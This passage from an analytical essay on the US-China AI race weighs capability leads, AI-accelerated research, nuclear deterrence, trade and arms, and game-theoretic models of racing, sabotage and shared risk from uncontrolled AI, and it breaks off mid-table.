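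A model can score about 3 per cent lower than a rival and still be seven months behind it. If one model answers 97 questions out of 100 correctly and the other answers 94, the second makes twice as many mistakes, and its developer may need months to get rid of them.

The choice of tests matters too. The Chinese company Moonshot published results on 35 tests for its Kimi-K3 model in July. Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

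What a lead of some months is worth depends on how fast AI improves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If a follower moves along the same path, its lag translates into these differences:

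| Follower's lag | Leader's time horizon as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 4.8 hours |
| 14 months | 14.8 | 1.8 hours |

A six-month lead in AI does not make a country three times as strong. A follower whose AI has an 8.5-hour time horizon may still produce the same military software as the leader if its engineers divide the work into smaller pieces. Many of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. A general choosing where to attack faces an enemy who is trying to make the choice fail, and may not find out for weeks whether it was right.

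Models do less well when success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful. A 50% success rate would also be far too low for many military jobs, such as telling an incoming missile from a passenger plane.

### Whether a modest lead would be enough

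In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the conditions necessary for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. One condition is a sudden leap in military capability. If improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or see the danger coming and interfere. Katzke and Futerman assume this condition without arguing for it, because they want to show that a race would be self-defeating even if its supporters were right that the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

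Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for a sudden leap in military power. The United States was the only country to have them from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during those years. America had few bombs at first, so the case doesn't rule out a decisive lead in some other technology. It does suggest that a rival may copy even a remarkable new weapon before the country that first built it can exploit it.

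Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a lead in AI would bring military dominance. Supporters of a race seem to expect that AI will reach a level at which the leader dominates everyone who is even one level behind. Dominance may instead require a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. A country with slightly weaker AI could still use it to repair its software, hide its missile launchers and design its own drones, which may be enough to deny the leader dominance.

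If each level took two months, a fifteen-level gap would require a lead of two and a half years, over four times the average American lead since 2023. Similarly, at MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimated rate of a century of progress per decade, a seven-month lead would equal about six years of ordinary progress. That would be a serious advantage, but armies often fight with equipment much more than six years old.

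In Powell's model, a lead brings victory only if it reaches a certain size. If the same is true of AI, setting the leader back would make its rival little safer until the lead came close to that size.

### Whether the lead will last or grow

A small lead could grow into a large one if AI speeds up AI research, because the country with the best AI would then improve its AI fastest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating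 AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Whether faster progress by the leader widens the gap between countries depends on how soon the follower speeds up too. Suppose A leads B by seven months' worth of progress at the old speed, and A's speed then doubles. If B's speed never changes, A leads by nineteen months' worth a year later. If B also doubles its speed after seven months, A's lead stops growing at fourteen months' worth. B can then cover that distance in seven months, so it is no further behind in time than before, although the capability gap has doubled.

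METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its assessment doesn't show how much faster the company is moving than its Chinese competitors, which can also use AI in their research. They can do so even with models that anyone may download, the best of which have lagged the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. China also has many companies that could close a gap. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American leaders with dozens of strong Chinese followers.

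A follower can also steal the leader's model. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security on which level 5 would keep out the most determined operations by powerful states. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3. One theft might erase a lead that cost billions of dollars to build, although the thief would still need enough chips and skill to run the model and improve it.

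Companies try to protect what they know. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. If AI also makes companies much better at keeping out spies, leads could last longer than they do now.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very fast acceleration would make it harder for people to keep control of the AI. A government that lost control of its system would gain no strategic advantage from it, however far ahead the system was.

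### Using a lead against a nuclear power

China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities, and superior AI would not give either of them dominance unless it removed that threat. Katzke and Futerman make removing it their other condition for a decisive military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could do this by making the oceans "transparent" so that submarines can be found, locating mobile missile launchers on land, or guiding a defence that shoots down every missile fired in retaliation.

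Fearon thinks neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence is likely. To disarm a well-prepared enemy, an attacker must destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment have to work, and nobody can rehearse the attack under real conditions. Better AI could improve simulations of the attack, but it would be hard to know whether their predictions had become more accurate.

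Destroying all of a rival's weapons is difficult even when each attack is very likely to succeed. If an attacker has to destroy 100 weapons and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each weapon, the overall chance is about 90 per cent, which still leaves the attacker with a one-in-ten risk of losing at least one city.

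The defender can make the attacker's task harder by using decoys or moving its forces at random. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a route, no AI has the information to predict the route before the order goes out. An attacker could try to disable the defender's command systems electronically, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, and states can isolate those systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

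Perfect defence is even harder to achieve. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and an enemy can add decoys or use something other than a missile. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

If Fearon is right, even a richer and better-armed country could not safely invade a nuclear power. He points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite secure against American invasion. He compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side can usually win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome.

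Fearon's argument depends on states adapting in time. He accepts that AI could improve the chances of a first strike against forces as they are arranged today, and that restoring deterrence could be expensive and dangerous. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can define what it could do. A threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect a disarming strike to work. Fearon identifies specific obstacles, and anyone who expects AI to overcome them has to explain how.

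Nuclear weapons also protect some things better than others, because a threat to risk nuclear war is believable when a country's survival is at stake and much less so over a remote island. Fearon gives the example of China using better targeting to try to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Subnuclear dominance could therefore be very valuable to either side, even if neither can achieve a strategic monopoly.

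### Whether the leader could promise restraint

A promise not to exploit a lead in AI is hard to believe because the same AI has civilian and military uses. In another chapter of the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors would need to see code, data and plans to tell military AI from civilian AI, which would expose the secrets each side most wants to protect. Public statements can make such a promise even harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which gives China and Russia reason to worry.

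Katzke and Futerman are nevertheless more hopeful about inspection, because a project to build superintelligence would be large and fairly separate from the rest of the economy, so other states could tell it apart from ordinary civilian AI. This seems plausible as long as the project needs enormous data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and hardware to eventually make such centres unnecessary, which would leave inspectors with much less to look for.

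Katzke and Futerman think states face a trust dilemma if inspection works. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

These numbers are meant to cover everything the states care about. If they covered only each state's own gains, the result would depend on λ. Mutual restraint would be worth 10 − 10λ to a state and racing alone would be worth 2, so restraint would be better only if λ were below 0.8. At a λ of 0.5, restraint would be worth 5. At 0.9, it would be worth only 1, and the states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

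Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first give a state a payoff of 3 if both states hold back and 4 if it races alone. They then lower the 4 to 3 because the race may bring no decisive advantage. This makes the state indifferent between the two outcomes, so a small change in what it expects could lead it to race or to hold back. They warn against reading much into the exact figures.

### What leaders believe

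λ could be high even if all five steps were false, because governments act on what they believe. In his chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect than on how close AGI is or what it will do. A government that wrongly thinks its nuclear weapons are about to become useless has the same reason to act as one that is right. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quicker to use force in a crisis.

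Mistakes are likely because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments might each go into a confrontation expecting to win. In the same volume as Mueller, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure what their rivals can do. She suggests that faster and more open development could make states safer by ending that uncertainty sooner.

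American and Chinese leaders may disagree about how much an AI lead matters. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI but wanted to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors, although China's armed forces were also interested in it. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then use the technology better, in which case sabotaging American research would destroy something China hoped to copy. If so, λ may be higher in Washington than in Beijing.

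Rendall and colleagues think an American race could change this. They warn that a rival might overtake the country that started the race, that the race might cause a war, and that people might lose control of the AI. They also doubt that leaders would readily attack a nuclear power to stop its AI programme, partly because many still regard superintelligence as science fiction. There would be less reason for that doubt if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

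Mueller advises the country leading in AI not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that the American government has limited influence over such claims, since AI companies attract investment by predicting enormous changes. If a company tells investors that its product will decide the balance of power, foreign defence ministries will hear that claim too.

### How λ differs between military uses

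The different parts of a military competition call for different values of λ. These are rough judgements for two nuclear powers with a modest gap between them:

| Use of AI | What a rival's equally good AI would take away | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | The chance to see first and to deceive | Low to moderate |
| Cyber operations | Most of the value of attack, less of the value of defence | Moderate to high |
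| Conventional forces | Most of the advantage in battle | High |
| Nuclear deterrence | Almost nothing while enough weapons would survive an attack | Near zero, then suddenly high |

An AI that translates intercepted messages or spots new missile sites in satellite pictures is useful whether or not the rival has one too. A country may even benefit from its rival's better analysis if it keeps the rival from mistaking a military exercise for an invasion. λ rises when the two sides are trying to find each other's forces first, or to hide something.

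The ability to break into a rival's computer systems loses much of its value once the rival can find and repair the weaknesses. But better defences also keep out criminals and other countries, so a country's own progress has some value regardless of what its main rival does. Any advantage from setting the rival back may also be brief, since the rival can repair a weakness at any time.

Conventional forces are the most consistently positional, because the result of a battle depends on how the two sides compare. For a country that is already ahead, λ may even be above 1, as it was for the leader with 200 units of performance against 100. But if Fearon is right about factories and training, a few months' difference between two countries' AI models changes the strength of their armies only slightly. Progress and sabotage would both bring small returns, and the government might do better to buy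 more drones than to spend on either.

Nuclear deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. Suppose a country considers itself safe as long as it could retaliate with at least 20 weapons. If a rival's better AI reduces the number that would survive from 150 to 140, the country is still safe, so the reduction gives it no reason to set the rival back. If the number falls from 21 to 15, the country could have an extremely strong reason to reverse the change. It could do that by damaging the rival's AI or by using its own AI to hide its weapons better. λ would be close to 1 if the two worked equally well, and higher if hiding weapons were harder than finding them. The country could also build more submarines and mobile launchers well before the number fell that low.

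## How much of AI's economic value depends on being ahead

A country loses little when its rival adopts the same AI for most civilian uses, such as reading medical scans. It may even gain if it imports the rival's cheaper goods. For AI used within a country's own economy, the positional weight (λ) is close to zero.

Profits from selling AI abroad depend more on being ahead. If foreign customers will spend $10 billion on AI services whichever country supplies them, a contract that one supplier loses goes to another. An early lead in sales may also last, because switching is expensive once engineers have built products around one supplier's tools. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre treat the contest to shape the world's AI systems as separate from the races to invent AI and to put it to work in the economy.

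Wealth becomes positional when it pays for weapons, even if the AI that created it has nothing to do with war. How much this matters depends on the share of its extra income that a rival spends on its armed forces. *Arming in the Global Economy* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2019) cites estimates that military spending in 2017 was 3.1 per cent of national income in the United States and 1.9 per cent in China. Suppose a rival earns an extra $100 from AI and spends $2 of it on arms, and a country has to spend $2 to offset them. The country then loses 2 cents for every dollar its rival gains, so its λ is about 0.02. If a hostile rival spent 30 cents of each extra dollar on weapons, λ would be 0.3.

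### A prize for coming first and a prize for coming second

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models the value of inventing AGI separately from the value of using it. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a payoff B by adopting it afterwards. A includes military advantage as well as new markets and influence over standards, so it is not purely economic.

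Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace, at which it does less to reduce risks. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also imposes a cost, c, on both, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers. The table shows what the United States can expect:

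| | China keeps to the baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps to the baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **US accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If China accelerates, both countries bear c whatever the United States does, so it accelerates too. If China keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises the American chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and the United States does it only if:

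(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers the baseline if it expects the other to keep to it.

Suppose A is 100, B is 60 and x is 0.3, so the extra chance of being first is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8. If c is 5, a country that accelerates alone gets 83 instead of 80, so both accelerate and end up with 75 each. If c is 12, a country that accelerates alone gets only 76, and two countries that trust each other will both go slowly.

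We can infer little about how hard countries will race from the size of A alone. If AGI were worth 1,000 to the first country to build it and 990 to the second, the same extra chance of being first would be worth only 2.

Comparing the gap, A − B, with B shows how positional AGI is. Suppose a unit of progress raises a country's chance of being first by 2 percentage points and also makes it better at using AGI, which is worth 1 per cent of B whoever gets there first. Taking a unit from its rival raises its chance by the same 2 points but doesn't help it use AGI. With A at 100, λ would be:

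| B | A − B | Gap divided by B | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 0.95 |

In the model as Abraham and colleagues wrote it, a country's effort affects only who comes first. A government would then value setting its rival back as much as making an equal amount of progress itself, and the difference in value between coming first and coming second would determine only how much it would spend on either.

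The model doesn't include sabotage, and adding it makes the coordination game less reassuring. A country that stayed at the baseline but secretly slowed its rival could raise its chance of being first without causing c. When c is 12, neither country would race alone, but either might pay up to 8 for sabotage that raised its chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent.

In a longer version, the countries choose a pace in every round until AGI arrives, and earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the example where c is 5, accelerating alone is worth 3 units more than going slowly when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect nine rounds of ordinary earnings first. Going slowly is then the better fixed plan if it earns at least a third of a unit more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, they can expect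 only one such round, so going slowly has to earn at least 3 units more. Racing is therefore more attractive to a country that believes AGI is close. However, a slower developer would usually earn less before AGI arrives, unless accidents drove away its competitor's customers.

The threat of a permanent race can make up for this. Suppose AGI again has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and a country earns 3 a round from accelerating alone, 2 if both go slowly and 1.5 if both accelerate. Going slowly together is worth 98 in total to each country, while breaking the agreement and then racing until AGI arrives is worth about 91. But the threat only works if each country can detect that the other has sped up.

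Abraham and colleagues recognise that B could be larger than A if the second country benefits from the first one's efforts, as Mueller thinks China might hope to do. They also note that the two governments may judge the gap between A and B differently.

### Inventing first or adopting widely

How close B is to A depends on how much of AI's value comes from widespread use. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. He expects a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, while people in national security, he writes, imagine a sprint that will end within a few years when one country produces AGI.

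Ding bases this on earlier general-purpose technologies, which are useful in many industries. For example, in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he attributes Britain's industrial lead to the spread of iron machine-making.

A country could gain more from using AI widely than from having the best AI. Suppose the best AI raises a firm's output by 20 per cent and slightly older AI raises it by 15 per cent. A country that uses the best AI in a tenth of its firms raises its total output by 2 per cent, while one that uses the older AI in four tenths of its firms raises it by 6 per cent.

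Adoption is slow because firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and learn which tasks the AI gets wrong. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which covered companies around the world that already used AI. Almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of AI agents, which take actions on their own, and only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Among all companies, the share using agents must be lower.

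Jackson adds that countries may have more accidents if they adopt AI early. Suppose AI brings each of two countries benefits of 10 a year, but the first loses 4 a year to accidents, while the second starts a year later, is more careful, and loses 2. By the end of the fourth year, both have a net gain of 24, and from then on the second is ahead. These figures are illustrative, and Jackson's own scenarios are also hypothetical, but they show how the first country to adopt AI could end up gaining less.

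China's emphasis on spreading AI through manufacturing and other sectors is closer to Ding's advice than the American approach is. American companies treat AI mainly as a tool for office and other mental work, according to Harvard's D3 institute. The online magazine War on the Rocks found little public evidence that the Chinese government regards an AGI breakthrough as a serious threat in the medium term. But China may not manage to spread AI as widely as it wants. ChinaTalk notes that, on Ding's analysis, the country is much worse at spreading new technology than most accounts suggest.

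If Ding is right, wrecking a rival's leading laboratory would do little harm to the rival's economy. Its firms could keep using their existing models, or open-weight models that are a few months behind. In the example above, a country that had to switch from the best AI to the older kind would gain 1.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent. To do much more damage, an attacker would have to stop thousands of ordinary firms from using AI.

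### If AI speeds up its own development

The main objection to Ding's view is that AI may speed up its own development, whereas machine tools did not design better machine tools by themselves. If this effect is strong enough for a small lead to grow, the follower's older models could become far less useful than the leader's.

AI might also remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption. A firm has to redesign its work around a tool, but it could hand a job to a sufficiently capable agent much as it would to a new employee. The country with the best AI might then lead in adopting AI as well as in developing it. It might also keep its best models for its own firms, which would reduce B. The superintelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would be the extreme case.

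Suppose two economies start out the same size and AI then makes the leader's grow by 30 per cent a year. If the follower's economy grows by only 5 per cent a year, it is 63 per cent larger after ten years, but its share of their combined output has fallen from a half to about 11 per cent. If the follower copies the technology after one year and then grows by 30 per cent a year, its share after ten years is about 45 per cent. The follower's share therefore depends far more on whether it can copy the technology than on who starts first.

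Growth of 30 per cent a year would also require a country to build power stations, mines and factories much faster than any large economy has done. Ding's view fits how firms were using AI in 2026. But that AI still needed a good deal of human supervision, so the firms' experience is a weaker guide to what would happen with AI that did not.

### What a rival gains from a country's progress

A rival can read published research, download open-weight models, steal the best models, or buy access to them and train its own on their answers. The share of a country's progress that its rival also enjoys, s, therefore depends on what the country spends its money on. It might be 0.9 for a better training method that the country publishes, since any skilled team can use it, and 0.1 for a data centre. Whether sabotage would benefit the country more depends on b/a, the damage it does to the rival for each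 unit of progress the country gives up. With λ at 0.5, b/a would have to be above 1.1 for sabotage to be better than the research, and above 1.9 for it to be better than the data centre.

A government worried about spillovers can keep its results secret, which is usually easier than sabotage, but its own researchers then learn less from one another. Spillovers also go in both directions. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, an American firm that uses one benefits from Chinese research without paying for it.

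Selling AI can help the buyer's country more than the seller's. Suppose a company charges a foreign factory $1 million a year for an AI service that saves the factory $4 million. The factory's country gains $3 million, and the seller's country gains at most $1 million. By Grieco's formula, the seller's government would want to stop the sale if k were above 0.5, even though its own company was ahead and making money.

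How AI's value is split between developers and users depends on competition. When several companies offer similar models, they have to cut prices to keep customers, so more of the benefit goes to users. Free open-weight models push prices down further. A leading company can charge a high price mainly for abilities that nobody else offers yet, and in AI that lead may last only a few months. Abraham and colleagues quote a 2023 estimate that AI could eventually be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. If competition stays strong, most of that value will go to the people and firms that use AI, wherever they are, and the part that depends on being ahead will be much smaller.

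### What a country loses when its rival is harmed

A country loses t for each unit its rival loses. This loss can come from customers who can no longer pay, suppliers who can no longer deliver, or researchers whose discoveries the country would have used. If the rival makes the electrical transformers for both countries' data centres, an attack that closes the transformer factory delays AI in both countries.

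*Arming in the Global Economy* models a loss of this kind. Two countries use weapons to compete for a resource such as oil, and each also buys goods that the other makes more cheaply. When one country arms and takes more of the oil, the other produces less for export, so the country that armed pays more for its imports. In the model, countries that trade with each other therefore have less reason to arm than countries that don't.

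The result changes if the two rivals sell the same product to a third country. Harming one rival's production then raises the price the other gets for its exports, which makes t negative. AI rivals could be in both positions at once. A country might depend on its rival's electrical equipment while the two countries' software companies compete for the same customers in Brazil. That country would lose from damage to the rival's equipment factory, but might gain business from damage to the rival's software company.

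Garfinkel and colleagues tested these predictions with data from the years around the end of the Cold War. Countries that traded more with their rivals spent less on their armed forces, while those that traded more with friendly countries spent more. The first result could also arise because governments that expect peace both trade more and arm less. The pattern remained when they used other methods to account for such problems, but they call it only suggestive evidence.

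For purely economic purposes, t only has to match λ to rule out sabotage, so it can be small. If a rival spends 2 per cent of its extra income on arms, λ is 0.02, and a country that loses 3 cents for every dollar of damage it causes (a t of 0.03) is better off leaving its rival alone.

### When trade pays for arms

A λ of 0.02 assumes that a country can answer its rival's new weapons with weapons of its own. This possibility is central to Morrow's case against the relative-gains argument in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* (1997). A state can use part of its gain from trade to match its rival's military spending, and it is better off trading as long as it doesn't have to spend the entire gain.

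In the deal that brings one state 10 and its rival 15, the rival might spend a fifth of its gain, or 3, on arms. The first state could match this and still have 7 left. Matching the rival would use up the first state's entire gain only if the rival spent two thirds of its 15. If the deal instead brought the rival 60, the first state would lose its entire gain by matching a sixth of that. Morrow concludes that trade should continue even between rivals unless the gains are very unequal or states spend a large part of them on their armed forces.

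The argument is weaker when offsetting a rival's weapons costs more than building them. If the first state had to spend 2 to offset each 1 that its rival spent, the rival could cancel the first state's gain of 10 by spending 5, a third of the 15. And if AI gave the rival a weapon that the first state did not know how to build, extra income would not immediately restore the balance.

A country that spends a steady share of a growing economy on defence can also buy a lot of weapons. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus predation and the gains from trade*, note that China's defence spending rose by 212 per cent in little more than a decade after 2005. In their model, two countries are at peace now but may come into conflict later, and each divides its income between consumption, saving and arms. If conflict comes, they split their combined output according to how heavily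 each is armed.

The smaller country gains more from trade in proportion to its size, and it puts a larger share of that gain into arms because it has less to lose in a conflict and more to win. Suppose trade brings the larger country 2 and leads the smaller one to raise its arms from 4 to 6, while the larger country's arms stay at 10. If a conflict divided an output of 60 between them in proportion to their arms, the larger country's share would fall from about 43 to 37.5. The larger country should therefore trade only if it thinks the chance of conflict is below about 37 per cent.

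Garfinkel and colleagues find that the larger country refuses to trade only when the two are very unequal in size. Otherwise, both are better off trading despite the danger of conflict. The United States and China are far too close in size for this to be a strong reason to stop trading. However, the model doesn't consider goods that directly improve a rival's weapons, as advanced AI might.

### Trading with an enemy

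Britain before the First World War shows that a government may trade heavily with a country it expects to fight. Germany's industry, which supplied its growing navy, ran partly on raw materials from British colonies and loans from London banks. British shipyards used German sheet metal, and the British armed forces bought German optical equipment, precision tools and even khaki dye. As Garfinkel and colleagues recount, trade between the two countries nearly doubled between 1900 and 1913, and grew by 10 per cent in 1913 alone. British officials thought that their country gained a good deal from this trade, whatever Germany gained (a high t, in the terms used here). Treasury officials even argued that cutting off trade during a war would damage Britain's own war effort.

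America depended much less on Japan than Japan did on America. Between 1937 and 1940, Japan imported 90 per cent of the petroleum it used, and 66 per cent of those imports came from the United States, so America supplied about three fifths of Japan's consumption. The State Department concluded that sanctions would do limited damage to the American economy. Between 1939 and 1941, the United States cut its trade with Japan by more than half. This was denial rather than sabotage, but the calculation is similar, because a low t reduces the economic loss to a country that does either.

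Liberman, who studied both cases, criticised earlier work for failing to distinguish policies meant to make a country safer from those meant to make it richer. A tariff on German steel, for example, might have protected British steelmakers without making Britain safer. The same problem arises with AI. A company that asks its government to keep out a foreign competitor's models on security grounds also has a commercial motive.

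If wealth can pay for weapons, governments should prefer to enrich their allies. *Alliances, Imperfect Markets, and Major-Power Trade* (Gowa and Mansfield, 2004) re-examines the link between alliances and trade using "new" trade theory, which emphasises the savings from producing on a large scale. AI companies can make these savings, since training a model costs a great deal once and serving each further customer costs far less. A company that spends heavily to serve a foreign market can't recover the money if that country's government later shuts it out. Investing in an ally's market is safer for the company, and the company's own government has less reason to worry about what the ally will do with the technology.

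Trade can also affect whether countries fight. In *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025), two countries arm and then either divide a disputed resource peacefully or go to war over it. War destroys some of the resource and ends trade, but the winner no longer has to arm against the loser. When war is only moderately destructive, large gains from trade can prevent it. If the gains are smaller, peace may last only when one country is much larger than the other. Countries of equal size arm more heavily, so each would save more on arms by eliminating its rival.

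That result would be worrying for the United States and China if a war between them were only moderately destructive. But Garfinkel and Syropoulos also find that when war is destructive enough, peace is stable even if there is almost nothing to gain from trade. A nuclear war would easily be that destructive. Trade in AI is therefore unlikely to be what prevents an all-out war between the two countries, but it could still discourage smaller attacks by giving each country more to lose when the other is harmed.

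## When a rival's AI is feared as a danger to everyone

A government that doesn't mind being behind and doesn't expect an attack could still want to stop a rival's AI project. It might think the project will produce a system that nobody can control, or one that terrorists could use to design a pathogen. Either disaster could kill people in both countries, so preventing it would be an absolute gain. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) observe that states might sabotage a rival because they fear either its strategic advantage or its misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also lists both fears.

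### Adding shared harm to the condition

Suppose that each unit of AI capability, whoever builds it, costs both states h in expected harm. When A advances by one unit, A loses h and B loses h too. A counts B's loss as a benefit worth λh, so the harm reduces the value of the advance by only h(1 − λ). Taking a unit from B spares both states the same harm, which makes sabotage more valuable by h(1 − λ). Without spillovers or retaliation, sabotage pays more when:

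b[λ + h(1 − λ)] > a[1 − h(1 − λ)]

The table shows the b/a above which this holds.

| λ | No shared harm | h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the basic condition, a state with a λ of zero never chooses sabotage. If h is 0.2, it chooses sabotage when this takes more than 4 units of progress from the rival for each unit the state itself gives up. Shared harm doesn't affect a purely positional state's choice, because a disaster that hurts both countries equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. Probably no government is that indifferent to shared harm, but one with a λ of 0.9 would give a shared disaster only a tenth of the weight that one with a λ of zero would.

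In practice h will vary from unit to unit. A better translation system adds almost nothing to the danger, whereas a system that can improve itself without supervision might add a great deal. Sabotage can also make the remaining capability more dangerous. Suppose B has 10 units with an h of 0.2, for a total harm of 2. If A destroys 3 units and B skips safety tests to catch up, h might rise to 0.3. The total harm from the remaining 7 units would then be 2.1, so A would have made both countries slightly less safe.

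### Whether a state would stop its own project

A state's own progress becomes worthless to it when h is above 1/(1 − λ), which is 1 if λ is 0, 2 if λ is 0.5 and 10 if λ is 0.9. A state that fears a common danger would therefore slow down at a much lower h than a positional one, which would try to stop its rival and continue its own development.

Even a state with a λ of zero might not stop alone. If h is 0.6, it still gains a net 0.4 from each unit of its own progress. But if both states advance by one unit, each gains 1 and suffers 1.2 in harm. Both would be better off if they stopped, as long as each could check that the other had done so.

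Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe what such a halt might involve in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept at a monitored site, and inspectors would have access to the chips. Members would disrupt other countries' superintelligence projects only if necessary. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty. They estimate that if it paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

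A state's willingness to accept a halt is better evidence of its motive if it expects to gain ground without one. Suppose A would otherwise advance by 1 and B by 0.8, and h is 0.6. If A's λ is zero, carrying on is worth −0.08 to A, so it accepts a halt. If its λ is 0.5, carrying on is worth 0.06, because B would lose more than A, and A refuses. B might accept a halt purely to stop A from pulling further ahead. With a λ of 0.9 and no shared harm, carrying on is worth 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 to B, so it would still welcome a halt.

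### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth between 0 and 1, depending on the size of the winner's advantage. If people lose control of the AI, both states suffer a harm, C, which can be greater than 1. The outcome also depends on the capability gap between the states and on how uncertain the technology is.

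A state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. Since a pausing state can still win, "pausing" here is closer to proceeding with every precaution than to giving up.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and uncertainty is low. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone wins about 82 per cent of the time, so racing is worth 0.695 − 0.123C. This is less than the value of pausing when C is above about 1.6.

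Pausing achieves much less if the rival is racing. It lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the rival will probably win with its risky system. It also cuts the state's own chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 18 per cent. A state will therefore pause on its own only if C exceeds about 8.9.

The formulas in the paper give these thresholds for C:

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
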